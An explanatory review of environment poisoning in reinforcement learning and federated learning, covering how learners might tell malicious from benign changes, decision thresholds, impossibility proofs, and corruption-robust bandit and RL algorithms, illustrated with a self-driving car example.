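# Telling malicious from benign changes in a training environment

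## What the problem is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent, or learner) learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, its surroundings respond and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Such programs play board games and video games, control industrial heating and cooling, and recommend products to shoppers. The training environment is everything the learner interacts with while it learns: the physics of its surroundings, the rewards, other agents and any data it receives. The deployment environment is the setting in which people later use the trained program.

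Training environments rarely stay the same. Sometimes they change naturally, as when a road wears smooth. Designers also change them on purpose, because a learner that has met many variations copes better with unfamiliar settings. Researchers call this domain randomisation. An attacker may also alter the environment so that the learner picks up something harmful or wrong, which is known as environment poisoning.

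Most of Xu's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, concerns attacks of this hostile kind and a way of recovering from them. On the last page of argument, Xu proposes, as future work, a method that identifies whether a change is malicious or natural and then resists or adapts accordingly. A learner that resisted every change would be hard to poison, but Xu considers such "blind robustness" a poor strategy, because varying the training environment is a common way to make what a program learns carry over to new settings. The proposed method would have to infer what kind of change has occurred and choose how the learner should respond, given that the inference may be wrong.

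### A car that learns in Singapore and drives in Moscow

Xu gives the example of a self-driving car trained in Singapore. The car never encounters an icy road during training, because icy roads are hard to reproduce in the tropics, so it isn't prepared for them in Moscow.

The standard mathematical description of the car's task is a Markov decision process. It contains a set of states, such as the car's position, speed and distance from the next junction, and a set of actions, such as steering, accelerating and braking. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each step has a numerical reward, perhaps a small gain for progress and a large penalty for a collision. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the car's rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means searching for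 the policy with the highest expected total of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Friction is part of the transition probabilities, not a separate item in that list. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking as hard as it can stops in about 14 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt. If the coefficient is 0.1, which is closer to ice, it needs about 98 metres. A policy that brakes 20 metres before a junction therefore stops the car in time on a dry road in Singapore but sends it through the junction on an icy road in Moscow.

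Environment parameters are adjustable physical causes such as friction, air resistance and slope. (Xu calls them hyper-parameters, a word that elsewhere usually refers to settings of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate.) The car cannot read them directly and can only detect their effects when it acts. Each setting of the parameters gives a different Markov decision process, so Singapore's roads and Moscow's roads are processes with the same structure but different parameter values.

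This also makes the parameters attractive to an attacker. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023) note in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* that surface friction lies outside the agent, where third parties can easily reach it. An attacker can make the test track slippery without access to the car's software or memory. The altered track still belongs to the family, because some real roads are slippery. Xu's attacks, which a later section describes, change the environment in this way.

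### Resisting, adapting and recovering

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed. A change in friction partway through training breaks that assumption, no matter who caused the change. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) describes two broad ways to respond, robustness and adaptation, which an agent can combine.

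Robustness here means that what the learner has learned stays stable when the environment changes. Adaptation means that the learner updates its policy to fit the changed environment. Engineers also use "robust" in a second sense, for a finished policy that drives well on many surfaces. Balloch observes that the simple way to get such a policy is to expose the agent to a wide variety of conditions during training. This works only if the agent learns from those conditions, so one that ignores every change during training is likely to be brittle afterwards, which is the tension behind Xu's request.

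Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, distinguish resilience, the ability to recover from an attack, from robustness, the ability to keep functioning under one. Xu uses both definitions. A resilient learner does not have to judge whether each change is malicious as it arrives, and Xu's recovery method relies on this. However, the poisoning takes effect before the learner can recover, and recovery requires some trustworthy information.

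### Intent, harm and relevance

People who ask whether a change to a training environment is malicious often want to know whether someone intended it to do harm, whether it does harm, and whether it resembles what the learner will meet in deployment. These three questions can have different answers.

Security work usually sorts failures by intent. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, lists poisoning as an intentional failure. It lists two others as unintentional: distributional shift, where a system cannot cope with a new kind of environment, and reward hacking, where a system exploits a gap between the reward its designers stated and the one they meant. This division helps lawyers and incident teams, who need to know whether there is a culprit, but it does not rank failures by the damage they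 do. A car can crash in the same way whether a saboteur oiled the track or it rained. The route by which a change arrives does not show whether it is malicious either, because, as Siva Kumar and colleagues point out, a poisoner typically needs no special privileges and sends in data just as a legitimate user would.

Some hostile changes do no lasting harm. Behzadan and Munir trained agents on two Atari games, Breakout and Pong, and began to tamper with the images when the agents were close to their best performance. Each image had a fixed chance of carrying a small distortion designed to provoke a wrong move. When that chance was 20% or 40%, scores fell and then recovered. The recovered agents played the untouched games almost as well as agents that had never been attacked, and were more resistant to later attacks of the same type. At 80% and 100%, the agents did not recover within the experiment.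 The tampering changed what the agents saw but not the physics of the games, so these percentages are little help in predicting the effects of a change in friction, for example.

Other attacks fail. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical test for whether an attacker who alters rewards can steer a learner, and applies it to versions of four standard control tasks. In 88% to 93% of the environments that the test classed as robust, depending on the task, the attacker could not get the learner to accept the attacker's target policy as the best one, as the test predicted.

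Innocent changes can also do a great deal of damage. Balloch discusses catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses its earlier ability after training on data that come only from a changed environment. If the car's designers train it only on ice for a month, it may become unable to drive normally on a dry road. In that case, the car would have done better to resist the change, even though nobody was attacking it.

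Whether a change is relevant to deployment is a separate question from the other two. If a saboteur ices the track of a car bound for Moscow, the sabotage is useful practice. If a programmer accidentally sets the friction too low in the simulator of a car that will never leave Singapore, the mistake is benign in intent, but the car learns to crawl along dry streets. For deciding what to learn, harm and relevance matter directly, and intent matters as evidence about them, because an attacker, unlike wear or weather, searches for the change that will hurt the learner most.

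Whether a change is malicious is also hard to observe. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shift by which component of the interaction changed, when it changed, and what effects appear in the data. The five components are the starting state, the observations, how the policy's actions are carried out, the transition dynamics and the rewards. In their experiments, they know which component changed because they changed it. They write that using the data to infer which component changed is a separate problem that remains open. Xu's request goes further, since a learner could establish that friction has dropped without knowing why.

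### When adapting is worth the risk

Suppose the learner can only estimate the probability that a change is malicious. It has two options, and the change is either malicious or benign, so there are four possible outcomes. The losses in the table are illustrative.

| | The change is malicious | The change is benign |
|---|---|---|
| The learner adapts | It learns what the attacker wanted: loss of 90 | It gains from the variation: no loss |
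| The learner resists | The attack fails: no loss | It misses something useful: loss of 10 |

The harm from resisting a benign change is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. In one of Balloch's experiments, lava in a maze became safe to walk on, which opened a shortcut to the goal. One of the learning algorithms, DreamerV2, never found the shortcut. Its agent kept taking the old route, so every trip was longer than it needed to be.

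Let p be the probability that the change is malicious. Adapting has an expected loss of p times the loss from adapting to an attack. Resisting has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from ignoring a benign change. The learner should adapt only if the former is smaller:

p × (loss from adapting to an attack) < (1 − p) × (loss from ignoring a benign change)

With the numbers in the table, this becomes 90p < 10(1 − p), so the threshold is p = 0.1. At p = 0.05, the average loss is 4.5 from adapting and 9.5 from resisting, so the learner should adapt. At p = 0.2, the losses are 18 and 8, so it should resist, even though the change is four times as likely to be benign as malicious.

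That last result is standard in decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) uses credit cards to show that a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a transaction gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase once it passes about 4%. The right threshold depends on the stakes, so a learner that controls a vehicle should not use a threshold chosen for one that recommends films.

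The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so losses of 900 and 100 would give the same threshold. The zeros in the table are a simplification, as the examples above show. Some attacks fail, so the 90 has to be an average over successful and failed attacks. Some benign changes do harm, so adapting to them also carries a loss. If that loss averages 4, the advantage of adapting to a benign change shrinks from 10 to 6, and the threshold falls to 6/96, or about 0.06.

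The learner also has to estimate p. It can start from a base rate and revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose one change in fifty is malicious. To raise p from 0.02 to the threshold of 0.1, the learner needs evidence that is about five and a half times as likely under an attack as under a benign change. The impossibility proofs in the next section construct cases where an attack and a benign change produce the same data. In those cases, p stays at 0.02 whatever the learner observes, so it adapts to every attack.

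In the credit card example, the rule also treats p, the probability of an attack, as fixed, but an attacker who knows the rule can change it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes fraudsters who discover that a huge transaction is likely to raise an alarm and switch to several smaller ones. The paper models such cases as a game in which the defender chooses a rule and the attacker observes it before choosing what to do, so the probability of an attack depends on the rule. This probability is hard to estimate because the usual game theory assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants, and attackers conceal that. The paper proposes that the defender write down a probability distribution over the attacker's possible aims and beliefs, simulate the best attack for each, and see how often each attack comes up. The defender repeats this for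 every candidate rule and picks the one with the best expected result.

Suppose the car's designers have records of 1,000 gradual changes in friction, of which 30 were malicious. Then p = 0.03, well under the threshold, so they let the car adapt to any gradual change, at a total loss of 30 × 90 = 2,700. Attackers learn of the policy and introduce 100 more attacks slowly enough to count as gradual. Now 130 of the 1,100 gradual changes are malicious, and p is almost 0.12. Continuing to adapt would bring a loss of 11,700. Resisting would bring a loss of 9,700, because the car would ignore 970 harmless changes that it could have learned from. Resisting is the better choice, but it still leaves the designers much worse off than before, and an attacker who only wanted to keep the car from learning about ice would succeed.

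## Proofs that training data alone may not reveal an attack

To prove that a learner cannot always recognise an attack, theorists describe two worlds, one with an attacker and one without. The learner observes the same things in both worlds but should act differently in each. Because it can base its actions only on what it observes, it acts the same way in both and is wrong in at least one.

### A slippery track in two worlds

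Halfway through the self-driving car's training, its test track becomes slippery, and the friction coefficient falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Two different situations could produce this change, with exactly the same skids and rewards. The designers may have coated the track because the car will drive on icy roads in Moscow, or a saboteur may have applied the same coating even though the car will drive only on dry roads in Singapore.

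Suppose we must pick one distance from a junction at which the car starts braking hard. The right distance is 98 metres in the first world and 14 metres in the second. At 98 metres, the car brakes 84 metres too early in Singapore, and at 14 metres it slides through junctions in Moscow. The midpoint, 56 metres, is 42 metres off in each world, and on ice the car would still enter the junction at about 33 kilometres an hour. Any other distance is more than 42 metres off in one of the worlds. Picking the distance at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two worlds still add up to at least 84 metres.

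The general argument has the same form. Suppose that every possible sequence of observations has the same probability in both worlds, and that every policy's losses in the two worlds add up to at least g. Then every learning algorithm has an expected loss of at least g/2 in at least one of the worlds. More data cannot help, because the additional observations are also equally likely in both worlds. If the worlds produce even slightly different data, the limit weakens, and a learner with enough observations may tell them apart.

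The difficulty also depends on the car having to use one braking distance everywhere. A car that can sense the road surface can use one distance for dry asphalt and another for ice, so learning from the slippery track does it little harm, no matter who coated the track.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves a version of the two-worlds result for physical systems. It studies controllers that engineers build directly from a machine's recorded inputs and sensor readings, without first working out its physics. An attacker can alter some of the stored readings. Suppose at some moment the file shows 2 for one sensor and 5 for another. In the innocent world, those are the true readings. In the other, the second sensor responds to the machine differently and really read 7, but the attacker subtracted the first sensor's reading from it. If the attacker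 does this at every moment, the two files are identical, so any detector that uses only the file must give the same verdict on both.

Knowing that the attacker altered only one sensor doesn't help. As Shinohara and colleagues point out, spare sensors expose tampering when engineers know how the readings should relate to one another, but here the engineers are trying to learn that relation from the file. The paper also proves that the unprotected readings are useless in the worst case, because every system that fits the protected readings also fits the whole file under some possible attack. A designer who wants the best worst-case guarantee can therefore ignore the unprotected readings. This strategy is close to the "blind robustness" that Xu rejects, but it is the best available in this setting.

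### Many sources, some of them hostile

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each device computes an update from its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the updates. Some devices may be hostile, and some honest devices may have unusual data.

Suppose ten sources each report a number, and a server has to estimate the average over the honest ones. Up to two of the sources may be hostile. Eight report 0 and two report 1. If all ten are honest, the correct average is 0.2. If the two that reported 1 are hostile, it is 0. An estimate of 0.1 is off by 0.1 in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. Having a thousand sources in the same proportions would not reduce this error.

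Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turn this into a theorem about training. Each source i has a loss function fᵢ(x), which measures how badly a model with parameters x fits that source's data. The server looks for the x that minimises f, the average loss over the honest sources. It learns about each loss function through its gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the slope at x. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

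- At most a fraction δ of the sources are hostile. They can send anything, and they can collude.
- At every x, the honest sources' gradients differ from their own average by at most ζ² in mean square. The number ζ² therefore caps the benign variation.
- The loss functions are smooth bowls whose curvature is at least μ, so each has a single lowest point.

For any algorithm the server might use, some set of sources satisfies these assumptions and makes the algorithm's expected loss exceed the minimum by at least a constant times δζ²/μ. Training longer or collecting more gradients does not lower this bound.

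The ten-source example is a small case of the general proof. Each source has the loss ½(x − a)², where a is the number it reports, so minimising the average loss gives the average number. If all ten sources are honest, the variance of their gradients is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If the two are hostile, the eight honest sources agree exactly and the variance is 0. Both cases satisfy a cap of ζ² = 0.2, and the server receives the same ten functions in each. The general proof places a minority of size δ at a distance of ζ/(μ√δ) from the majority, which puts the two correct answers ζ√δ/μ apart. In this example, δ is 0.2 and μ is 1, so those distances are 1 and 0.2.

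The unavoidable error rises with ζ², so a server that has to accept more benign variation also lets attackers cause more error. If an honest minority could plausibly report 10 instead of 1, two hostile sources could report 10 as well, and the unavoidable error would grow from 0.1 to 1. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, split a server's error into a part that shrinks with training and a part that remains because of hostile sources. They prove lower bounds on both parts and give algorithms that match them up to logarithmic factors, so another method could improve on them only slightly under the same assumptions.

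Experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues with images of handwritten digits show that defences can ignore honest data and can fail to filter out hostile updates. In one test there were no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others. A defence that takes the median of the updates reached 98% accuracy when the sources had similar data but 80% when their data differed, because it learned the common digits and ignored the rest. Simple averaging, which includes no defence, stayed at about 99%. In another test, 5 of 25 sources were hostile and copied the updates of one honest source. The server cannot filter out these copies because each is identical to an update that an honest source sent. When the sources had different data, averaging reached 93% accuracy, while the median defence reached 64% and Krum, a defence that picks the update closest to its neighbours, reached 37%.

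The paper's first remedy is to average the updates in small random groups before applying a defence, which makes the defence's inputs more alike. This raised the median defence from 64% to 79% and Krum from 37% to 53%. Averaging reduces the error to the same order of magnitude as the floor but cannot remove the floor.

Karimireddy and colleagues get round the floor by changing the assumption about benign variation. They replace the fixed cap ζ² with B²‖∇f(x)‖², where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the honest average and B is a constant. At the best x, that gradient is zero, so the permitted variation is also zero and one model must suit every honest source. They argue that this typically holds for models with enough parameters to fit everyone's data at once. They prove that if B² is small enough relative to 1/δ, the gradient of the honest average shrinks to zero as training continues. Honest updates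 therefore agree more and more closely, which makes hostile ones easier to spot.

The ten sources don't meet this condition, because no single number suits both groups. They could if the two sources that reported 1 had driven on ice, the other eight on asphalt, and each report named the surface. A larger model could then learn an answer for each surface. The escape therefore works when honest sources differ because they have met different situations that the model can recognise, but not when they give conflicting answers about the same situation. It also concerns overall accuracy, and the paper doesn't address backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. A model that fits all the honest data may still have learned from attackers how to act on inputs that no honest source supplied.

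### Attacks on a sequence of tasks

A server with many sources can at least compare them at the same moment, but a learner whose environment changes over time sees one situation after another and has to decide how much to update each time. Hu and Duan (2026) study this as a game between an attacker and a defender in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

The learner receives T tasks in order. After task t, it chooses new parameters w that minimise

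(average loss on task t) + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

where wₜ₋₁ is the previous model and the second term is a penalty for moving away from it. The defender sets the strength of the penalty for each task through a matrix Hₜ, which weights the different directions of movement. A strong penalty makes the learner resist the new task, and a weak one lets it adapt. Methods of this form are known as regularisation-based. The attacker knows the current model and data, and can add a disturbance to a task's data whose expected squared size is at most M. The attacker tries to maximise the learner's excess risk, which is its loss over all the tasks beyond that of the best single model, and the defender tries to minimise it.

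Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways:

- **Frequency.** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number however long training lasts.
- **Size.** An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- **Mean shift.** A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages to zero.

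Theorem 3.1 covers attacks that are frequent and shifted, and attacks that are frequent, unbounded and non-shifted. For each kind, there are problems on which no regularisation-based method can guarantee that the excess risk converges to zero. This holds even when all the tasks come from the same distribution, so the learner faces no real change.

The proof for shifted attacks needs only one number. Suppose the car is estimating a friction coefficient whose true value is 0.7, and the attacker lowers every task's readings by 0.2, so that they average 0.5. The car starts from an estimate of 0.3. Each new estimate is a weighted average, with weight cₜ on the old estimate and 1 − cₜ on the new reading. After T tasks, the expected estimate is

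0.5 + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T) × (0.3 − 0.5)

If the car adapts, the product of the weights shrinks towards zero and the car's estimate settles at the attacker's value of 0.5. With every weight at one half, the estimate is within 0.0002 of 0.5 after ten tasks. If the car resists strongly enough to keep the product away from zero, part of its original error remains permanently, even without an attack. No setting of the weights therefore lets the car both correct its original error and resist a steady attack.

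The algebra in the proof assumes the weights are fixed in advance, but the two-worlds argument extends the conclusion to learners that choose them from the data. If the coefficient is 0.5 and nobody is attacking, the readings are the same as under the attack, so every learner is off by at least 0.1 in one of the two worlds. This makes frequent shifted attacks hard to separate from legitimate changes of task. A single poisoned task stands out against the clean ones around it, but when the attacker shifts every task in the same direction, no clean tasks remain for comparison, and the data look like those of an ordinary environment with a different coefficient.

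Frequent noise without a shift does damage in another way. The learner can average it out if its size is bounded, but averaging T tasks reduces the variance by at most a factor of T. If the attacker's variance grows as fast as T, averaging more tasks doesn't reduce the variance that remains. Averaging 100 tasks with a variance of 100 leaves a variance of 1, and so does averaging 10,000 tasks with a variance of 10,000. The learner may then know that someone is attacking and still be unable to recover the right answer.

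Hu and Duan summarise which cases a defender can handle:

| Frequency | Size of each attack | Mean shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence, using a detector that compares consecutive tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Convergence, faster with a penalty designed for the attack |

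In the third row, the harm from a fixed number of attacks shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With K poisoned tasks among T, the bound on the excess risk is proportional to K²/T, so for ten poisoned tasks it is a hundred times smaller after 100,000 tasks than after 1,000. That guarantee applies to linear regression in which the attacker changes only the target values. The proof of the faster convergence in the last row covers a special case of the same linear model.

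The results in the first two rows are less discouraging than they look. "No guarantee of convergence" means some error remains, but the error may be small. An attacker who shifts every friction reading by 0.01 prevents convergence but barely affects the car's braking. The proof also assumes the attacker poisons every task, so it does not show how much harm poisoning one task in ten could do. The definitions describe what happens as T grows without limit, so they are hard to apply to a single training run. In their experiments, Hu and Duan poison 10 tasks out of 100 and treat the attack as infrequent, although an attacker who kept up that rate would count as frequent.

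### How far the proofs reach

All these theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that a typical attack is one of them. To stay hidden in the way the proofs require, an attacker has to reproduce a plausible benign change, which takes knowledge and limits the harm. For example, two hostile sources can report 1 without being detected only if honest sources sometimes do. If they report 100 when no honest source would, they can be detected. Shinohara and colleagues assume that their attacker has complete knowledge of the system and its data, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

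Worst-case proofs also leave out how likely each world is. If the server assigns a 2% chance to the two sources being hostile, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196. That is off by only 0.004 if the sources are honest and by 0.196 if they are hostile, so the server is usually accurate but has almost no protection against the rare attack.

Theorem 3.1 covers only regularisation-based methods. Other methods store examples from earlier tasks and mix them with new data. In one of Hu and Duan's experiments with occasional shifted attacks, one such method held up better than a standard regularisation-based one, which Hu and Duan attribute to its stored clean examples. The two-worlds argument still holds. Stored examples help only because the attacker could not reach them, which makes them a form of trusted data.

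Shinohara and colleagues show that a controller can use trusted data to expose tampering in the rest of a recording. The controller first uses only the protected part of the recording, and adds small random variations to its commands so that the readings show more of the machine's behaviour. It then learns from live readings how the unprotected sensors relate to the protected ones. It applies that relation to the old recording to work out what the unprotected sensors should have read, and any difference from the file exposes the tampering. In the earlier example, the controller would learn from live readings that the second sensor should have shown 7, so the 5 in the file must be false. The reconstruction is exact, but the proof requires a linear system without noise, protected sensors that are enough to determine the machine's state, and live readings that the attacker cannot alter.

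Information from outside the data can also distinguish the two worlds. The designers might learn from maintenance logs that nobody on their team ordered a new coating for the track, or they could run a braking test on a surface the saboteur could not reach. The proofs do not rule out either method, because both give the learner information beyond the observations the two worlds share.

Defences that use only the training data have to rely on assumptions, which are often unstated. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats on. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, so it is unclear why a detector should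 flag them. The researchers also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model label the whole picture "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues then identify the assumptions behind several families of defence. Some assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones in the model's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that do not. Others assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger can be as large as a hat. Another defence assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, but attacks that leave the labels correct can violate this. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. If a natural feature is stronger, they argue, it would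 make a better backdoor than the planted one, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. They therefore judge a feature by how much control it gives an attacker rather than by who put it there.

Other guarantees assume a limit on either the attacker's total tampering (a corruption budget) or benign variation. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution. The part of the error caused by hostile sources is then roughly proportional to √(ε/n), where ε is the fraction of sources that are hostile and n is the number of examples per source. If each source supplies 10,000 examples instead of 100, that part shrinks tenfold. The floor that Karimireddy and colleagues proved does not shrink with more examples, because an honest but unusual source remains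 unusual however many examples it supplies.

*Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (Ghosh, Hong and colleagues, 2019) allows honest sources to differ, but only by belonging to one of a few well-separated groups. The server sorts the sources into groups and trains a separate model for each. The guarantee requires each honest group to outnumber all the attackers combined, so with two attackers it would not protect an honest group of two.

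A limit on benign variation is useful only if benign sources stay within it. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) assumes a cap like ζ² because separating honest from hostile sources is infeasible when honest ones can differ arbitrarily. But *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) points out that the usual cap fails even for simple least-squares regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data. If one honest source has the loss ½x² and another has x², their gradients are x and 2x. The gap between them grows with x, so no fixed number can cap it for every model the server might try.

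## Guarantees that hold when changes are limited

A learner can have guarantees without knowing who caused a change, provided that the size, frequency or duration of changes is limited. Most of these guarantees bound regret, which is how much less reward the learner gets than a stated benchmark. The choice of benchmark replaces a judgement about intent, because it determines in advance which changes the learner should follow.

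### One drop in reward, two benchmarks

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. There are no states, so the learner's choices do not affect the arms' later rewards.

Research on attacks compares the learner with the best arm in the uncorrupted environment. If arm a truly pays μ(a) on average and the learner pulls arm aₜ in round t, its regret is the sum over all rounds of

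μ(best arm) − μ(aₜ)

Tampering changes what the learner sees but does not move this benchmark. Research on real change uses dynamic regret, which Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg (2026), in *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes*, define as the sum over all rounds of

μₜ(best arm in round t) − μₜ(aₜ)

where μₜ(a) is what arm a pays on average in round t. Here the benchmark moves with the environment.

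Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 0.5, but for 200 rounds A appears to give only 0.3. If the drop is real, a learner that ignores it loses 0.2 per round, or 40 in total. If the drop is fake, a learner that switches to B loses 0.1 per round, or 20 in total. As with the slippery track, the observations are the same in both cases, so no learner can be right in both. A learner that pulls A in a third of the rounds loses about 13.3 either way, and no other split between the arms has a smaller worst-case loss.

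By the rule used earlier for the car, the learner should switch to B if the probability that the drop is fake is below two thirds. This threshold is higher than the car's 0.1 because switching because of a fake drop does less harm than ignoring a real one.

Regret can be measured against an uncorrupted environment whether or not an attacker caused the corruption. A restaurant's ratings may fall because competitors post fake reviews or because there is building work next door. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) treats both as corruption of a mostly stable pattern. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) also measures regret against the uncorrupted environment, but for farming, where pests and bad weather distort the results.

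The limits on change also differ in what they measure. A corruption budget C caps total tampering, which is the largest gap on any arm between the observed and true reward in each round, summed over all rounds. The fake drop uses 200 × 0.3 = 60 of this budget. A change budget L caps the number of times the true averages change, and a variation budget caps the total size of those changes. The table applies all three measures to disturbances of arm A during 10,000 rounds.

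| Disturbance | Corruption | Number of changes | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drop of 0.3 that lasts 200 rounds | 60 | 2 | 0.6 |
| A drop of 0.3 in 200 separate single rounds | 60 | 400 | 120 |
| A permanent drop of 0.3 halfway through | 1,500 | 1 | 0.3 |

Corruption accumulates for as long as a disturbance lasts, whereas the other two measures increase only when something changes. A corruption budget therefore suits scattered disturbances, and a change budget suits a few lasting ones. The choice between them depends on how long the designer expects changes to last.

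### How a learner tolerates corruption

Active arm elimination, a common bandit algorithm, pulls the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once the data show with high confidence that another is better. Lykouris and colleagues point out that because the algorithm makes most of its decisions early, an attacker can make it drop the best arm by corrupting only a number of early rounds proportional to log T, where T is the total number of rounds.

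If the designer knows C, the algorithm can widen its margin of error. Tampering that totals C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the algorithm adds C/n to the margin for an arm it has pulled n times. The wider margins reduce the total reward even when nobody attacks. With C = 60, the extra margins for A and B add up to less than the true gap of 0.1 only after 1,200 pulls of each arm, and pulling B 1,200 times instead of A reduces the expected total reward by 120.

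Lykouris and colleagues reduce this loss by running two copies of the algorithm. A fast copy makes most of the choices and assumes no corruption. A slow copy makes the choice in each round with probability 1/C, so on average it encounters at most one unit of corruption. The attacker knows how often the slow copy acts but cannot predict when. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too, which corrects the fast copy's mistakes.

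If C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log T copies, each acting half as often as the one before. With C = 60, the sixth copy acts in one round out of 64 and is exposed to less than one unit of corruption on average, so it can correct the copies that act more often without knowing C. The scheme's weakness is that its regret bound multiplies C by the regret the learner would have had without an attack.

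*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaces the product with a sum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its bound is KC plus the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, where Δ is the gap between an arm's average reward and the best arm's. The algorithm never drops an arm permanently. It works in increasingly long periods, chooses arms in each period using estimates from the previous one, and still pulls poor-looking arms a few times, so an arm that looked bad because of early tampering can recover.

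No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. Suppose one arm pays 1 and the other pays 0, and an attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess, so it loses C/2 on average, as Lykouris and colleagues show. This holds even if the learner knows C.

### Corrupted dynamics

In bandits, a regret bound with an additive C term can also be derived more simply. Algorithms such as EXP3 require no assumptions about how rewards are generated, and they keep regret on the observed rewards to roughly √T. For any sequence of pulls, the observed and true totals differ by at most C. Regret on the true rewards is therefore at most 2C higher, with at most C from the learner's total and at most C from the benchmark's.

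This shortcut fails when an attacker can also change the transition probabilities, for example by altering friction. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) cites a proof that no learner can keep its regret growing more slowly than T if transitions can change without limit. If the transitions stay fixed, however, learners can handle rewards that change arbitrarily almost as well as fixed ones.

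*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee for learners that face corrupted rewards and transitions and see only the results of their own actions. An attacker may corrupt C of the T training episodes. The algorithm combines eliminating bad actions with optimism, which means trying the action with the highest plausible value. Eliminating bad actions and choosing at random among the rest fails when reaching a useful state takes a long run of correct actions, because random choices almost never get there, and the regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. In the worst case, the algorithm's regret bound still multiplies C by √T.

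Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the first bound for this problem that adds a corruption term to √T. They measure the size of the corruption instead of counting corrupted episodes, and they separate reward corruption Cᵣ from transition corruption Cₚ. Their bound is of order

√T + (1 + Cₚ)(Cₚ + Cᵣ)

If the attacker alters only rewards, Cₚ is zero and the bound is √T + Cᵣ. If the attacker alters friction, the corruption term can grow with the square of Cₚ. This version of the bound assumes that the attacker chooses the corruption before seeing the learner's policy for the episode. If the attacker sees the policy first, the bound is √T + (Cₚ + Cᵣ)².

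Wei and colleagues remove the square and reach a bound of √T + C without knowing C. The table shows each bound for T = 10,000 and C = 60. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the environment, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Work | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues (2019) | (1 + C)√T + C² | 9,700 |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 3,700 |
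| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 160 |

If each episode's reward lies between 0 and 1, the regret cannot exceed 10,000 anyway, so a bound of 9,700 offers almost no protection.

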